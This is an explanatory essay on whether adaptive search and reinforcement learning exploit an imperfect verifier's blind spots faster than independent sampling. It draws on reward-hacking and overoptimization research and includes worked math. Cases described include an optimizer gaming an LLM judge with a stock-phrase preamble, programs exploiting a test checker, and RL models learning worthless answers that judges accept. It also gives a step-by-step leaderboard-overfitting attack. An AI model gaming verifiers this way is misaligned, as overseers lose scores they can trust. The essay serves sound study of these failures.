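# Does adaptive search exploit an imperfect verifier faster than independent sampling?

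## What are a verifier's blind spots, and what makes a search adaptive?

A large language model rarely answers a hard question the same way twice, and its answers vary in quality. A common way to get better results without further training is to collect many attempts and have a second program, the verifier, pick the best. The verifier may be another model or a set of automated tests, and it makes mistakes. One can sample the attempts independently or use the scores of early attempts to guide later ones, which is called adaptive search. Adaptive search often saves effort, but researchers disagree about whether it also leads sooner to answers that the verifier overrates.

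Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a steered process of this kind applied to legal documents. One language model checked contract clauses for breaches of policy and wrote a short rationale for each verdict. A second model, the judge, compared that rationale with one from a human reviewer. A third, the optimizer, rewrote the first model's instructions in response to its failures, and the system kept a rewrite only if the pass rate did not drop. The judge gave heavy weight to certain stock terms, and the optimizer eventually produced instructions to begin every rationale with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the checking model's precision in finding defects did not change.

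Nothing in the earlier edits had pointed the optimizer towards that preamble, so the case shows that a steered search can find a judge's weakness unaided. It cannot show that steering made the search faster. Wahi's field report uses single runs on test suites that mostly hold fewer than twenty cases, and it has no batch of unguided rewrites for comparison. A few hundred unguided rewrites might have produced the same preamble.

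### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

The *generator* is the model that proposes candidates, and a *verifier* is anything that scores candidates to help choose one. The verifier gives each candidate a *proxy score*, which stands in for the *true quality* it ought to measure. In Wahi's system, the candidates are rewritten instructions, the generator is the optimizer, the proxy score is the pass rate, and true quality is how well the instructed model spots bad clauses.

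Verifiers differ in how much of an answer they check. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model that solves 2x + 4 = 10 with nonsensical steps but still reaches x = 3. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts this. A *process reward model* scores each step of an unfinished answer and may catch the nonsense when it first appears. Xiao and Zhu also recommend formal checkers, such as a program that runs the model's code, and consider their verdicts completely reliable. Those verdicts are reliable only about whether an answer meets the rules as written. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) used an executable checker for a problem about sets of integers, and had to add checks on types and values after programs exploited it. For example, the checker now rejects integers too large for safe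 64-bit arithmetic.

Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they estimate it with a stronger or held-out check. The standard design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge, trained smaller reward models on that model's labels, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores, which served as the proxy for quality. As the proxy score rose, the large model's score first rose and then fell. *Overoptimization* is the region past that turning point, where a higher proxy score goes with lower true quality.

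A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, defines a gap for each answer:

gap = true quality − proxy score

A *blind spot* is a set of answers for which the gap is strongly negative, meaning the verifier scores them much higher than it should. *Wrongful pruning* happens when the gap is strongly positive: the verifier gives a good answer a low score, and a search that relies on the score discards it. The same flaw can produce both. In another of Wahi's cases, a model flagged a clause that did not belong in the contract and gave a sound reason, but the judge failed the answer because the explanation lacked a particular phrase.

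The two errors are easy to confuse in experiments because both lower accuracy. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found that in 77% to 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and the problem set, the verifier had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Such errors reduce *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one generated candidate is correct. They don't prove that the search had found a blind spot, because the answers it kept need not have scored especially high. Evidence of exploitation has to show a high proxy score and low true quality in the same answers.

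Nor do the errors cost the same, and which is worse depends on what the procedure does with the verdict. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained a model on its own accepted programs and kept the number of programs fixed. Hiding three quarters of the correct ones changed later performance by 0.03 percentage points, which is nothing. Letting in a quarter of wrong ones cost 1.58 points. Under reinforcement learning the picture changed, because there a wrongly rejected program actively pushes the model away from a correct solution. In a search that backtracks out of dead ends the ranking reverses: according to *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), a wrongly abandoned branch may take the solution with it, whereas a dead branch that the search keeps only wastes a limited amount of time. (Readers of both papers should beware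 of the term "false positive", which means a wrong acceptance in one and a wrong abandonment in the other.)

### Drawing blindly and drawing with feedback

*Independent sampling* draws all its candidates without using any score and chooses among them afterwards. It is called *best-of-n* if it returns the candidate with the highest proxy score out of n. *Adaptive search* is any procedure that uses earlier scores to choose the next candidates.

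Beck and colleagues provide an unusually clean comparison of an adaptive and a non-adaptive method. Both methods repeatedly show a fixed model a computer program and ask for an edited version. They differ only in the program shown, which is always the original in repeated sampling and the best found so far in Hill Sampling. Different early scores would have changed the programs Hill Sampling produced later, but not those from repeated sampling. This dependence on earlier scores is a useful test of whether a procedure is adaptive, and four families of methods pass it, one of them only in part.

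**Beam and tree search** work on partial solutions. In the beam search that Yu and colleagues studied, the generator writes K partial solutions, the verifier selects the best b, and the generator extends each of those into K/b new ones. This repeats until the solutions are complete. Monte Carlo tree search can also return to an earlier branch, and it splits its effort between untried branches and those that have scored well.

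**Refinement and evolutionary loops** work on finished answers. The generator receives a previous attempt, often with its score or a critique, and writes a new one. Hill Sampling is close to the simplest version. Evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve keep a collection of past programs and use several of them as starting points.

**Bandit allocation** uses past results to decide how to divide samples among prompts, problems or branches. It is named after the problem of a gambler who must split coins between trying slot machines with unknown payouts and playing the best one so far. The procedure in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) learns from past results when to run a resource-intensive check and when to keep sampling. It is a borderline case of adaptive search because feedback affects only how many candidates are sampled and which ones get that check, while new candidates still come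 from the same distribution.

**Updating the generator's weights**, usually by reinforcement learning, changes the model based on the scores, so they also affect its answers to later questions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. Training made such words more common, even in answers written without the nerdy prompt.

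### What "faster" can mean

A claim that one method exploits a verifier faster than another needs a unit of measurement. Counting candidates misses differences in how many verifier calls and tokens (the word pieces a model writes) each method uses per candidate. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* adds up the resources used for generation, for light scoring and for more intensive checks, with a separate rate for each. Yu and colleagues count only complete solutions, which makes their beam search look more efficient than it is. At each step, the search writes and scores eight partial solutions for every one it keeps, so a "sample size" of 32 involves 256 partial solutions per step, while repeated sampling makes 32 plain attempts.

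A fourth yardstick is *KL divergence*, which measures how far a method has moved the distribution of chosen answers from the generator's own. For each answer the method returns, we divide the probability that the method returns it by the probability that the generator writes it unaided. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the answers the method returns, and its unit is the nat. If a method returns only answers from a set that makes up a thousandth of the generator's output, and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged, its KL divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues put it at roughly 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

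Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, even though it gives tidy curves for any single one. A method can increase the divergence through changes unrelated to the score. If training made a model open every answer with the same greeting, for example, the divergence would grow, but the proxy score and true quality might not change. They suggest the proxy score as another measure of how hard a method has optimized, and by that measure best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked far more alike.

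The invented figures below show how much the comparison depends on the choice. Each row shows how much a method has used, on average, when a blind-spot answer first scores highest. The refinement loop needs fewer candidates, but it scores each draft three times to average out noise. It also writes a critique before each revision, which raises the tokens per candidate from 500 to 1,000.

| Yardstick | Independent sampling | Refinement loop | Which exploits faster? |
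|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 | 80 | Loop |
| Verifier calls | 200 | 240 | Sampling |
| Tokens generated | 100,000 | 80,000 | Loop |
| KL divergence, in nats | 4.3 | 7.0 | Sampling |
| Proxy score gained, in points | 2.0 | 1.5 | Loop |

Tokens and verifier calls matter to someone with a fixed budget. The last row of the table helps show whether a search is merely efficient or is drawn to errors in particular. A method that raises its score quickly finds both good and overrated answers sooner, so counting candidates cannot distinguish these cases, but comparing true quality at equal proxy score can. In the table, the loop enters the blind spot after a smaller rise in score than independent sampling does, so efficiency alone does not explain why it gets there sooner.

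### The hypothesis and its two rivals

The hypothesis is that, for the same budget, adaptive search reaches a verifier's blind spots sooner than independent sampling does, so its proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Any procedure that selects the highest score tends to select candidates the verifier has overrated. Best-of-n does this once, at the end, while a guided search does it at every step and then builds on what it chose. For this reason, *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) describes the search itself as turning a verifier's imperfections into a selection bias. Wahi similarly argues that a loop optimizes toward the judge's errors instead of averaging them out.

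On one rival view, the same mechanism works just as well for good answers. Feedback multiplies whatever scores high, and if the verifier is mostly right, most of what it multiplies is better. Beck and colleagues saw this benefit when they gave each method the same number of completions. On packing 26 circles into a square, only variants of Hill Sampling reached the top scores, and the best run set a record among published methods. On the problem about sets of integers, there was no significant difference. Their repaired checkers came close to measuring the real objective, so higher scores meant better solutions. With a looser verifier, a single run can both improve the answers and exploit the verifier's errors. *SpecBench* (2026) follows coding agents through long searches and measures at each step how far validation test results overstate the program's real quality. The gap did not reliably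 close as the search went on, and it often widened among the worst cases, although longer searches also gave the agents more chances to make real improvements.

The other rival view is that a search may never come near the blind spot. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model against judges that accept certain worthless answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone opening brace. For each type of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the model wrote it before training by how often the judge accepted it. The type with the highest product was the first to take hold in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the type with the highest acceptance rate was first in only 6. Even a glaring flaw is therefore fairly safe from this kind of search if the model almost never writes the answers that exploit it. The original model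 wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and Lyu and colleagues had to seed them by fine-tuning before they could study them. Runs from a model without the seeded answers showed no exploitation within 300 training steps.

Feedback can even stop a search from reaching a blind spot. In one of their runs with two planted patterns, the judge accepted the second more readily than the first, but by then the model had stopped writing the second and continued to use the first. Independent sampling keeps drawing from everything the generator can write, so with enough draws it will find the rare flaws too. But in the main runs of the same experiments, once a winning pattern had begun to earn rewards, it earned them at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate the starting model would have achieved, because each success made the next more likely.

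## How far does independent sampling alone exploit a verifier?

With enough draws, independent sampling finds any flaw that the generator can stumble into. Suppose a share p of the generator's answers to some question lies in a blind spot. One draw misses the blind spot with probability 1 − p. No draw affects another, so all n draws miss with probability (1 − p)^n, which gives

chance of at least one blind-spot answer = 1 − (1 − p)^n

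For p = 0.001, this is about 10% at n = 100, 63% at n = 1,000 and 99% at n = 5,000. Real blind spots can be much rarer. In Lyu and colleagues' unseeded model, p was about 0.00011 for the worthless answers, so a thousand draws would include at least one only about 10% of the time.

Best-of-n returns such an answer only if it draws one and that answer outscores every other candidate, so the formula gives an upper limit on how often best-of-n exploits the blind spot. For small p, that limit is close to n × p. Whatever scores the verifier gives, picking one of n independent draws can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw. Adaptive search has no such cap, because it can change what the generator is likely to write next.

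The formula applies to one question at a time, so using a p averaged across questions overstates the danger. The same mistake is well documented for correct answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Blind spots are probably concentrated in certain questions too. If one question in ten has a blind spot with p = 0.01 and the others have none, the average p is 0.001. A thousand draws per question will then hit a blind spot on about 10% of the questions, rather than the 63% that the formula predicts from the average.

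### What the KL divergence of best-of-n limits

Gao and colleagues' figures for the KL divergence of best-of-n come from the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. It can be derived by ranking all the generator's answers by proxy score and letting u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of n draws lands below u with probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula. The KL divergence is therefore 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

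Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-n soon returns the higher-scoring one almost every time as n grows. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing without limit. The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely appears twice among the n draws, which is a reasonable assumption for long essays but not for short answers.

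The bound limits how far the output drifts on average, but it only weakly limits how often a search exploits any particular blind spot. If p is again 0.001, best-of-100 returns a blind-spot answer at most 10% of the time. A procedure that had the same KL divergence, 3.6 nats, but solely favoured the blind spot could return such answers 62% of the time, about six times as often.

### Random noise and systematic error

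Some verifier errors are random, so the same answer gets a different score on each call. Others are systematic, and the verifier overrates the same answer every time. Best-of-n favours answers whose scores are inflated by either kind of error, but averaging several calls reduces only the random kind. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated scoring, together with a finer scale and separate criteria, improved both a verifier of long agent tasks and best-of-n selection.

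Iyengar's data, which cover eight judge models and answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, show where repeating judge calls stops helping. On MATH-500, a 500-problem set, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, while accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 percentage points of accuracy at n = 64.

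Taking a majority vote over several verifier calls makes the more likely verdict even more likely. If each call independently has a 40% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, a nine-call majority accepts it 27% of the time. If each call has an 80% chance, the majority accepts it 98% of the time, so the extra calls make this error more common.

*UniScale* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Across 105,840 samples, its verifier's scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, meaning a random right answer outscored a random wrong one about 81% of the time. The scores of wrong answers were widely spread, which the paper attributes to random uncertainty rather than systematic overrating. But a verifier that overrated the same tenth of wrong answers on every call would also produce a wide spread, and only rescoring the same answers would distinguish the two explanations.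 The AUROC also averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, whereas best-of-n with a large n depends on the few highest-scoring answers.

### Light and heavy tails

The size of the errors among the top-scoring samples depends on how quickly large errors become rare, where the error is the proxy score minus true quality. Roughly, the error is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls at least exponentially as x grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, and an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. For a heavy-tailed error whose chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x³, doubling x makes exceeding it only eight times rarer.

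In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the average true quality of answers above a proxy score threshold changes as the threshold rises. Best-of-n is similar because its winner usually comes from about the top 1/n of scores. They assumed that the proxy's error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently light tail, such as a normal one, and quality has no upper limit, average true quality rises without limit. If the error's tail is heavy and quality's is much lighter, average true quality falls back to the generator's average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

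Suppose quality and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. A proxy score of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from quality of 3 and an error of 3 than from average quality and an error of 6. In this case, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality. Best-of-100 sampling raises the proxy score by about 3.5 points and true quality by 1.8, and best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.6 and 2.3. With more samples, the verifier overrates the selected answer by more, but the answer's true quality also keeps rising. If errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from a single extreme error, and the answer is usually mediocre.

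Heavy tails also make KL divergence a weaker safeguard. Kwa and colleagues show that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with almost no divergence. If it produces answers that score around t with probability c/t, they add about c to the average, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found light ones. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and a targeted search over strings of tokens found no enormous scores. This is good evidence about common errors but weak evidence about rare ones, because by the formula for blind spots, 16,000 samples would miss a flaw that appears in 1 of every 100,000 answers about 85% of the time.

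Nor do light tails guarantee anything if errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. They give an example in which quality is normal and the verifier is exact, except for answers of middling quality between −1 and 1, whose scores carry wide but light-tailed noise. The highest scores then go to lucky middling answers, so selection cannot push average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, since the better middling answers need less luck, but the gain stops either way.)

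### How true quality can move as n grows

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true quality can change as n grows: it can rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. They predict which will happen from whether higher-scoring answers are actually better at each end of the proxy ranking. If they are better near the bottom but worse near the top, true quality rises and then falls. They saw this pattern in experiments with small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels made wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

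Their theorem is too strong. It rules out any other curve for any bounded measure of true quality, but the proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. In a simple counterexample, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the verifier measures it perfectly except that it adds ten points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality.

| Samples, n | Chance of a blind-spot answer | Average true quality of the winner |
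|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.74 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.99 |

True quality rises, falls and rises again as n grows. Around n = 2,000, often only one or two answers have the bonus, and one of them wins, so the winner's quality is largely luck. At n = 100,000, about a hundred answers have the bonus, and the verifier picks the best of them. The four curves cover every case in which true quality changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking, but here it changes direction twice. Someone who stopped testing at n = 100 would see only improvement, and someone who stopped at 2,000 might wrongly conclude that further sampling could only hurt.

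A different approach is to bound the damage without knowing the curve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-n with an ideal policy that favours good answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the shortfall in true quality is at most

C/n + √(n·ε²)

ε² is the verifier's mean squared error over the generator's ordinary answers. C measures how much more likely the ideal policy makes its answers than the generator does. Huang and colleagues call C "coverage", which is different from the share of problems with a correct candidate. C/n shrinks as sampling turns up good answers, while √(n·ε²) grows because best-of-n can make wrongly scored answers up to n times as common. Suppose a fraction p = 0.001 of the generator's answers are worthless but get the full score of 1, and the verifier scores the rest exactly. Then ε² = 0.001,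 and √(n·ε²) reaches 1, the full range of the score, at n = 1,000. At that n, the chance of sampling at least one of the worthless answers is 63%.

The best n under this bound grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), so a verifier with a tenth of the error supports about 4.6 times as many samples. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like √(n·ε²). These are worst cases, and ordinary verifiers can do much better. With n = 8,192 and the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selection by a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 5.6%. Reward models with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. Larger reward models were not always better, however. On MATH, the gain was 42% with the 3-billion model and only 22% with the 7-billion model.

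### Verifiers that only accept or reject

A test suite usually gives a pass or a fail, so its errors have no tail, and the damage they do depends on how many of the passing answers are wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* using HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They sampled programs until one passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger set of hidden tests. However long the sampling continues, the accuracy of this method can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. For several weak models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

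When they also set the penalty for returning a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for compute. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

Iyengar has since turned the ceiling into an exact formula. Let c be the chance that one draw is correct, τ the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones it accepts. A draw passes with probability s = τc + f(1 − c). If the system returns a random accepted answer, then

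chance of returning a correct answer = (τc/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The right-hand factor is the chance that at least one sample passes, and τc/s is the ceiling. On a single problem, their product never falls as n grows, so a pass/fail verifier limits the benefit of more samples without causing overoptimization. The ceiling can still be low. The MATH-500 judges had τ = 0.93 and f = 0.51 for a single call, which gives a ceiling of 65% on a problem the generator solves half the time and 17% on one it solves a tenth of the time.

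*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that returns the first answer to pass the verifier. Its result implies that the system's accuracy exceeds that of a single unchecked draw by c(1 − c)(τ − f)/s. A verifier that accepts nearly every correct answer therefore adds little accuracy if it also accepts nearly every wrong one. The system needs 1/s draws on average, so it stops sooner with a lenient verifier. With the MATH-500 judges and c = 0.5, it would stop after an average of 1.4 draws.

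Iyengar shows that when a system returns the top-scoring answer, its accuracy approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score scale as n grows. That share may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. Choosing by a combined score from many verifiers reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500 for n between 4 and 64, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same method reached only about 43%, less than a single judge call.

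A verifier's error rate also depends on the generator. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs passing the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more false positives from weaker models, because they counted the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and that a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%. With the error rates above, 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, against 12% of the weak model's.

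Reward models showed a similar effect, which Iyengar removed by setting a separate passing score for each generator. With a single fixed score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers more often from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar set each generator's score so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. This fix can't be applied to a pass/fail test suite, which has no passing score to adjust.

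## When, in theory, does feedback lead to a blind spot sooner?

The n-fold cap on best-of-n does not apply to adaptive search, but whether adaptive search reaches a blind spot much sooner depends on how the verifier scores answers close to it. Suppose a verifier overrates answers that contain 20 particular cues, such as stock phrases and a confident opening, none of which makes an answer better. Each cue appears in half of the generator's answers, independently of the others. One answer in 2^20 then contains all 20, so independent sampling takes about a million draws on average to find one.

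Now suppose each cue adds one point to the proxy score. A search can then find the full set of 20 cues in at most 21 verifier calls. It uses one call to score any starting answer and one more for each cue. For each cue in turn, it adds the cue if missing or removes it if present, then keeps whichever version scores higher. Mathematicians call this problem OneMax, and *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) proves that n + 1 calls are enough for n cues even if the search can store only two candidates at a time. A simpler search, which changes a random cue each time and keeps the change if the score rises, needs about 60 calls.

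Independent sampling also benefits from partial credit, though less. The best of 1,000 draws typically has 17 of the 20 cues, so nearly all of the million draws are needed to get from 17 to all 20.

If only the full set of cues changes the score, feedback is almost useless, because each failed call rules out only the combination just tried. The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the best possible average for this "needle" problem as (S + 1)/2 calls, where S is the number of combinations. For 20 cues that is 524,288.5 calls, about half of what independent sampling needs, and the whole saving comes from not repeating combinations.

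Many verifiers probably fall in between. If the 20 cues come in four groups of five and only a complete group raises the score, a search can try all 32 versions of one group before moving on to the next, and it needs at most 125 calls. The score can therefore rise in quite large steps and still guide the search, provided that the search can find each rise by chance within its budget. The judge in Wahi's legal system gave weight to several stock terms, so its scores may have risen in such steps. The lone opening brace in Lyu and colleagues' experiments offered no intermediate steps, since an answer either was the brace or was not. A process reward model also gives a search intermediate feedback, because it scores answers before they are complete.

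Adaptive search also needs a generator that can make partial changes. The 21-call search could alter one cue and leave the other 19 alone, but a language model that revises an answer often rewrites much more. Suppose each revision flips every cue with the same probability, and the search already has 19 of the 20 cues. To finish, a revision must add the missing cue without losing any of the others. This takes 53 revisions on average if the flip probability is 5%, and 347 if it is 20%. At 50%, each revision is independent of the original, and the last step alone takes an average of 1,048,576 revisions, the same as independent sampling.

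Random noise in the scores also makes the slope harder to follow. If the noise on each call has a standard deviation of one point, only 76% of comparisons between two single scores correctly show whether a cue helps. Averaging six calls for each version raises this to 96% but takes six times as many calls.

### A slope that passes through good answers

Most verifiers also reward things that make an answer better. Suppose that 10 honest cues, such as a correct intermediate result, each add 2 points to both the proxy score and true quality. Another 20 spurious cues each add 1 point to the proxy score but take 0.5 off true quality. A steepest-ascent search tries each missing cue and adds the one that raises the proxy score most. If it starts with no cues, it adds the honest ones in its first 10 steps, because they raise the proxy score more, and then adds the spurious ones.

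| Stage | Verifier calls | Honest cues | Spurious cues | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 5 | 141 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Step 10 | 256 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Step 20 | 411 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Step 30 | 466 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Best-of-1,000 (average) | 1,000 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 32.1 | 10.4 |

Overoptimization begins after 10 steps, when true quality peaks at 20. True quality then falls to 10 while the proxy score rises from 20 to 40.

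In the last row, each cue again appears in half of all answers, so the average answer has 5 honest and 10 spurious cues, for a proxy score of 20 and a true quality of 5. Each honest cue adds 2² × ¼ = 1 to the variance of the proxy score and each spurious cue adds ¼, so the variance is 10 + 5 = 15 and the standard deviation is 3.87. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy score is about 32.6. The covariance between proxy score and true quality is 10 × 1 − 20 × ⅛ = 7.5. Dividing this by the variance gives 0.5 points of true quality per extra proxy point on average, so the winner's true quality is about 5 + 0.5 × 12.6 = 11.3. This estimate is slightly too high because the normal approximation ignores the limited number of cues. An exact count gives the 10.4 in the table.

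The adaptive search overoptimizes, but it ends up only slightly worse than best-of-1,000 and uses fewer than half as many verifier calls. It is better at an equal proxy score. At a score of 32, steepest ascent has a true quality of 14, compared with about 10.4 for best-of-1,000. Independent sampling would eventually reach the same final answer, with all 30 cues, but this would take about a billion draws. The adaptive search does harm here because it can go so far past the point where it should stop.

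Small changes to the numbers change the conclusion. If each spurious cue lowered true quality by a full point, steepest ascent would end at 0 and best-of-1,000 at about 3. If each spurious cue added 3 points to the proxy score instead of 1, the search would add all 20 of them first. Its true quality would fall to −10 before the honest cues raised it to 10, so stopping early would give a worse result. A search that accepts any improvement, in random order, gains a third of a point of true quality per step on average and reaches 10 without peaking earlier. The average true quality of many such runs would therefore show no sign of overoptimization, although each run ends with the same 20 spurious cues.

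Because the points in this example add up, a search does not have to go step by step. It could score one answer with no cues and 30 answers with one cue each, then put every cue that raised the score into a 32nd answer. Only that last answer depends on feedback, and it gets the highest possible proxy score.

### Overfitting to a fixed set of labels

Statisticians know a version of this trick from the study of holdout sets, the labelled examples that researchers keep back to measure a model's accuracy. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that this measurement is reliable as long as the model does not depend on the holdout set, but that the usual guarantee no longer holds once a score has influenced the choice of the next model. In the terms used here, the score on the holdout set is the proxy score, accuracy on new data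 is true quality, and overfitting is the difference between them.

How large the difference can get depends on whether the candidates respond to feedback. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the standard results for k queries to n labels, leaving out constants:

guesses fixed in advance: error of about √(log k / n)

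guesses built from feedback: error of up to about √(k / n)

A counting argument that Dwork and colleagues use connects the two. Suppose each query returns only a yes or a no. A series of k replies has at most 2^k possible outcomes, so the search can end at no more than 2^k different candidates. The search's rules determine those candidates before anyone looks at the labels, so the first formula applies with 2^k in place of k. Since log(2^k) is proportional to k, the limit becomes √(k/n).

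*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that reaches this rate. It targets the public leaderboard of a machine learning competition with yes-or-no labels, and the attacker knows nothing about the labels at the start.

1. Submit k random lists of labels.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Throw away every list that got fewer than half the labels right.
4. For each example, take a majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

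With 4,000 labels, the lists that survive step 3 are right about 50.6% of the time on average, by luck. One list's advantage is too small to be useful, but the lists are independent, so in a vote their advantages add up while the rest of their guesses largely cancel out. The table shows the expected leaderboard scores, calculated with a normal approximation. Both methods have a true accuracy of 50% throughout, because random lists contain no information about new examples.

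| Random lists, k | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard greatly overstated the final submission, which did no better than chance on the other 8,000. (Their own leaderboard design, the Ladder, withstood the attack by reporting only clear improvements.)

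As Feldman and colleagues point out, an attack of this kind is barely adaptive. All k lists are independent draws, and only the final vote uses the scores. The two columns of the table come from the same draws and the same scores. Returning the best of 1,000 lists overstates accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and combining them overstates it by 11.1, so one adaptive step is enough to make the overstatement much larger. A system that samples many answers independently and then asks a model to merge the highest-scoring ones also takes such a step, although it may look like best-of-n.

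### How often the worst case happens

These formulas describe what a search designed to overfit could do. Ordinary use often overfits much less. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. Overfitting is also harder when there are more possible labels. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. Their best attack overfitted by only about 3% after 5,000 queries, even though they started from a good model.

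In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had language-model agents write training code for eight machine learning tasks. The agents saw a validation score after each attempt and made up to several hundred attempts per task. On all eight tasks, their scores on hidden data kept pace with their validation scores. Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints in these runs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one.

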